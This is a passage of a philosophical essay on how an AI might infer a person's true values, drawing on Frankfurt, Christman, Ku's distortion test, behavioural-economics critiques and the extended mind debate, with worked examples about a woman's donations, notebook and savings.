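That gives an AI a workable place to stop, but a person's settled view can be worse than their unexamined feelings. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery. When the chance comes, Huck can't do it and blames himself for being weak. An AI that followed his endorsed principle would have helped him report Jim. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (1999) used this case to argue that praise and blame depend on how deeply a motive is rooted in someone's whole personality, whether or not they endorse it. If the same is true of values, the AI has to consider much more about Huck than his opinions about himself.

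Other people can also cause someone to endorse a desire. Alfred Mele (1995) imagined a dean who wants Beth, an easygoing philosopher, to work as hard as her colleague Ann. Brainwashers secretly instill Ann's priorities in Beth overnight. Beth then endorses her new devotion to work as fully as Ann endorses hers. Frankfurt accepted that, on his view, how a person came to identify with a desire doesn't matter in such cases. Applying this view to value extraction would be dangerous, because an AI could change Ana's endorsements along with her desires, as in the circularity problem with AI assistants.

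John Christman (1991) made a desire's history part of the test. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted the process that produced it, had they paid attention to that process with their ability to reflect intact. Beth would probably have resisted the brainwashers. The condition is harder to apply to Ana's upbringing, because it gave her the standards she would now use to decide whether to resist it. Nobody can avoid this problem entirely, but an AI can avoid making it worse by not changing Ana's standards before asking what she endorses.

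### What Ku means by a distortion

Ku's test also depends on how a value arose. Ku treats a change in Ana's values as a distortion unless it comes from satisfying her own higher-order standards. A simulated future with few distortions has a high degree of "agential identity", which Ku compares to personal identity. In the comments on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku says this helps the AI avoid uncovering the dispositions of "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion".

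The following numbers are invented. In one possible future, Ana studies the evidence about charities and decides to send 90% of her donations to the malaria charity. In another, she picks up her friends' enthusiasm for the local museum and sends the malaria charity only 30%.

| Future | Fit with her standards | Agential identity | Likelihood | Share to malaria charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies the evidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 90% |
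| Follows her friends | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 30% |

If the AI weighted these futures only by likelihood, it would get a share of 42%. If it instead multiplies the three weights in each row, the first future has a weight of 0.162 and the second 0.096, and the weighted average is about 68%. Ku would combine the futures with a social welfare function instead of a simple average, but for the same purpose. Either way, the AI gives less weight to a likely future for Ana when her own standards don't lead there.

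A commenter objected that much of what makes a person unique lies in their distortions. If the AI removed everything that departed from ideal reasoning, people might all end up with the same values. The commenter also asked how Ku could tell a bias from a taste, since people might disagree about which is which.

Ku answered that the method looks for each person's own higher-order standards, without assuming what they are, and does not define distortions as departures from a universal norm. Ku suspects that in humans these standards amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Ku adds that even a shared standard can preserve differences between people if it takes each person's current state into account. For example, a standard of keeping one's harmless tastes would let Ana keep liking lentil soup and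 her neighbour keep disliking it.

This is a good answer for the quirks Ana already has, since Ku's definition applies only to changes, but it is less convincing for quirks she has yet to acquire. Suppose she comes to love jazz because her neighbour plays it loudly. None of her standards required her to value jazz, so by the definition this is a distortion. People come to care about many things this way, including their friends. Ku could reply that Ana's standards include being open to new experiences, so they permit the change even if they didn't require it. But if permission is enough, permissive standards would also allow some of the influences that Ku wants to exclude.

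The physical cause of a change in someone's desires doesn't determine whether the change is a distortion. If the schoolteacher asked for surgery because he wanted to be rid of his urges, the operation changed his desires in a way that satisfied his standards. The same is true if Ana takes an appetite drug to want less food. But if a Parkinson's patient takes a dopamine agonist so that he can walk, and then starts to gamble, his new desire doesn't satisfy any of his standards. It is a distortion even though he chose to take the drug.

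The result also depends on when the AI scans the schoolteacher. If it scans him before the tumour grows, the urges that appear later count as a distortion. If it scans him afterwards, the urges are among his starting values, and the distortion test can't remove them. Only his own standards can then rule them out, and they probably would, since he knew that he was doing wrong. If the tumour had damaged those standards as well, they would be less likely to rule out the urges.

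### The inner rational agent

Economists face a similar problem when they measure how well off people are. They traditionally treat people as better off when they get what they prefer, but experiments often show that preferences depend on details that shouldn't matter. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to sell it, while others who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which price is mistaken.

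Many behavioural economists respond by trying to work out what people would choose if they had full information, attention and self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The economists don't literally believe in such an agent, but they assume that people would have consistent preferences if nothing interfered with their reasoning, and they give no psychological account of the reasoning that would produce those preferences.

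Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is more prominent on the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination and taking whichever is more prominent. Joe may therefore be making no error, and there may be no hidden preference for an AI to find.

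Infante and colleagues accept that people can make ordinary mistakes. In their view, someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made one, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Fred's choice of the wrong box is the same kind of mistake.

Drawing the boundary at the skull doesn't assume an inner rational agent. Joe's brain both weighs health against pleasure and draws his attention to the front of the counter, so a method that reads his whole brain doesn't treat either process as a shell around an inner agent. The criticism applies more strongly to a boundary around only the deliberating part of the brain. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, and the reflective part might have consistent preferences of its own. But Infante and colleagues point out that reflective thinking evolved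 later and may mainly support the older processes, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to make sensible choices alone. The same criticism applies to a wide boundary if the AI assumes that a couple and their notebooks would have consistent preferences without interference.

The criticism only partly applies to Ku's method. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku describes selecting a decision algorithm by "maximizing charity", which means interpreting the brain as sensibly as the facts allow. But the algorithm must also match what the brain does in every state. If Joe takes whatever is at the front, his algorithm has to take it too, so Ku can't dismiss Joe's habit as interference at this step.

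The later step, which works out Joe's rational utility function, comes closer to assuming an inner agent. Ku wants to extrapolate from a person's normative reasoning, not from "the entire, contradictory kludgy mess of a human brain". Suppose half of Joe's simulated futures end with him preferring cake and half with him preferring fruit. Ku's method would still merge them into one function, but any ranking of cake and fruit would depend on the merging rule, not on a preference Joe had all along.

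Infante and colleagues don't object to constructing a ranking if nobody mistakes it for a discovery. They call this regularisation, and give the example of a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose past answers were inconsistent. The doctor can fit a consistent model to those answers without claiming that the patient's preferences were consistent. The distinction affects what an AI should do for Joe. An AI that treats its ranking as a discovery that he really prefers fruit might hide the cake, while one that treats the ranking as its own construction has a reason to let him choose.

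In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) suggests a way to correct preferences without assuming an inner agent. Beck looks for the version of a person whose attitudes are consistent with each other and otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual person's. For example, someone might intend to stay healthy, believe that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and still intend to choose cake. Replacing the intention to choose cake would resolve the conflict, but so would giving up the intention to stay healthy. Beck acknowledges that several corrected versions may be equally close to the actual person. This approach assumes less about human psychology, but an AI would still need to know whose attitudes to correct and whether a pledge in a notebook is among them.

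### Asking the person where they end

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the correction of preferences partly by saying that people can confirm or dispute an account of what matters most to them. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues ask who would do the confirming. Joe regrets the cake when he notices his waistline in the mirror, but when he is hungry in the cafeteria, he thinks that life should have room for small pleasures. His answer to which situation brings out his true self might also depend on where he is when asked.

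Letting Ana choose her own boundary runs into the same problem, because the AI must first decide whom to ask. A condition from the theory of knowledge can help. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup add it to Clark and Chalmers's requirements for extending a mind into a resource. The person must have a reliable and non-circular way of endorsing the resource's reliability. Otto has trouble meeting this condition because he can't use his notebook to confirm that the notebook is reliable.

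One could adapt the condition to authority by requiring that a person endorse an influence while not under it. To decide whether Ana's husband should have a say, the AI would ask her when he isn't there. It would ask about the assistant before she has discussed the matter with it, and about the drug when she isn't taking it. This would exclude a gambling machine that a player wants to keep using only while he is playing it. A test of use and trust would include this kind of hostile scaffolding.

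The procedure still needs a starting point. It can't test Ana's brain by removing it, because she can't answer anything without it, but that is also a reason to start there. It doesn't prove that her brain is all she is, or that every part of it should count. Nor does it settle whether she should be hungry or full when she answers. If her answers differ between the two, her view of herself isn't settled, and the AI shouldn't pick the answer it finds easier to act on.

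### Is damaging a notebook like damaging a brain?

Some philosophers think that being part of the decision process has moral consequences of its own. Neil Levy proposed two versions of an ethical parity principle in *Neuroethics* (2007). In the strong version, altering the things people use to think is, other things being equal, ethically on a par with altering their brains, because the mind extends into the world. In the weak version, the two are on a par to the extent that our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes outside it.

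Suppose an AI wants Ana to support the food bank, and could alter either her memory or her notebook. Either change would deceive her and take the decision away from her. If those are the reasons for objecting to the change in her memory, they apply equally to the change in her notebook. The weak principle therefore protects the notebook even if Rupert is right that it is only a tool. The principle also allows for differences between the notebook and the brain, such as the fact that Ana could keep a spare copy of her notebook but not of her brain.

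Carter and Orestis Palermos argued in 2016 that if minds extend into devices, damaging someone's device could be a personal assault. Palermos summarises the argument in Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023). Under his feedback-loop test, a laptop used to write an essay could count as part of the writer's mind, but the desk under it would not. Installing malicious software on the laptop would then damage part of the owner's mind and person, not just their property.

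Palermos also thinks information on such devices may deserve as much privacy as information in the brain. One option is an absolute legal ban on others accessing it. He recognises that a ban could do harm, for instance by blocking access to information that could prevent a terrorist attack, and that it is hard to decide which devices count for each person. For value extraction, treating Ana's notebook as part of her mind would give an AI a reason both to read it and to ask her permission first.

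The argument about assault concludes that a person has been damaged because their mind has been damaged. Philosophers can accept that damage to a notebook or laptop is damage to someone's mind and still deny that it is damage to the person.

### An extended mind without an extended self

Harris (2019), in *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?*, separates two versions of the extended mind thesis. In one, Otto has beliefs that are partly in his notebook. In the other, the beliefs belong to a further agent, which Harris calls Otto+, made up of Otto and the notebook. Harris defends the second version and concludes that Otto's mind can be part of something larger without Otto himself expanding.

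Harris's version of the thesis deals with some of its stranger consequences. Suppose Otis, a chemistry student, copies his textbook onto cards and consults them during an exam. It seems wrong to say that Otis knows chemistry, but Otis and his cards together might know it. Harris's version also answers Rupert's worry about the telephone directory, because the directory's owner needn't personally believe every number in it.

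Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, examines arguments based on several theories of personal identity and concludes that the self cannot extend. Harris argues that if Otto included his notebook, he would have no serious memory problem, but the notebook only compensates for his Alzheimer's disease and doesn't cure it. A sailor on Hutchins's navigation team also doesn't become the team by working in it. Another argument uses Derek Parfit's idea that a later person is the same as an earlier one if their psychology is continuous and has not branched. Once Otto starts to use the notebook, both Otto and Otto+ (Otto with the notebook as part of him) continue the earlier Otto's psychology, so continuity can't show that he is now Otto+. A critic could answer that there is only one agent, who has grown, and that Harris finds a branch only by assuming there are two. The points about the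 disease and the crew don't need that assumption.

Olson argues in *The Extended Self* that the extended self doesn't follow from the extended mind unless thinking beings are bundles of mental states. If Ana is a bundle and one of her commitments is partly on paper, then part of Ana is on paper. But if she is a living animal that has mental states, one of those states might depend on the page without the page being part of her. Her reputation, for instance, depends on what is in other people's heads, but those heads aren't parts of her.

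If Harris is right, proving that the notebook is part of a mind doesn't show that its contents are Ana's values. They might be the values of Ana+, and an AI built to serve Ana would need a separate reason to act on them. The AI shouldn't serve Ana+ as an additional person either, because anyone could then gain influence over a social welfare function by buying a notebook. On this view, destroying the notebook is wrong because it takes away something Ana relies on, much as hiding a blind man's white cane would harm him. That harm can be very serious even if the cane isn't part of him.

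### Ana's drug, notebook and savings

Suppose Ana started taking the drug because she wanted to be less interested in snacks, and she still thinks this was a good idea when she isn't taking it. Her weaker appetite then passes all the tests: she endorses it, she brought it about to satisfy her own standards, and she endorses it even when the drug isn't influencing her. Her donations on those afternoons are even easier to defend. In the earlier example, giving is worth 6 to her with or without the drug, so the drug doesn't create her wish to give but weakens a competing desire, as she wanted.

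Her approval covers only the effects she took the drug for. If she also stops enjoying dinner with her husband, that is a side effect, like the patient's gambling but much milder. The AI should point it out and ask whether the drug is still worth taking, ideally when she is off it. It shouldn't infer that she no longer values those dinners.

The pledge in the notebook also does well on Ku's test, since Ana wrote it after thinking about it and would defend it without consulting the notebook. The test has trouble with the version of the case where she thought two charities equally good and picked one. Her standards didn't favour the malaria charity, so a strict reading would discard her attachment to it as a distortion. That seems wrong, because people are entitled to settle a tie and stick with the result. The test should therefore count choices that her standards left open, provided she made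 them herself. If an AI or a stranger had picked the charity and written it down, that choice would have no authority under the same standards.

Her savings involve a decision she delegated and a number she never considered. She endorses her husband's role in choosing the fund, so an AI has good reason to leave the choice with him. Her endorsement gives him authority over the decision, but it doesn't make his caution one of her values. His authority has limits because she wants above all to keep her home. If a very cautious fund would grow too slowly to pay for that, the AI should tell them both, and she could take the decision back.

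Nobody asked Ana about the 5% contribution, and she has never looked at the figure. She has never tried to change it, but that isn't satisfaction in Frankfurt's sense, which has to come from understanding. An AI shouldn't protect the 5% as something she wants. It also shouldn't raise it without telling her, since paying in more would leave her less for her donations and other spending. It could show her what she would have at 5% and at 8%, and what each would cost her now, and let her choose.
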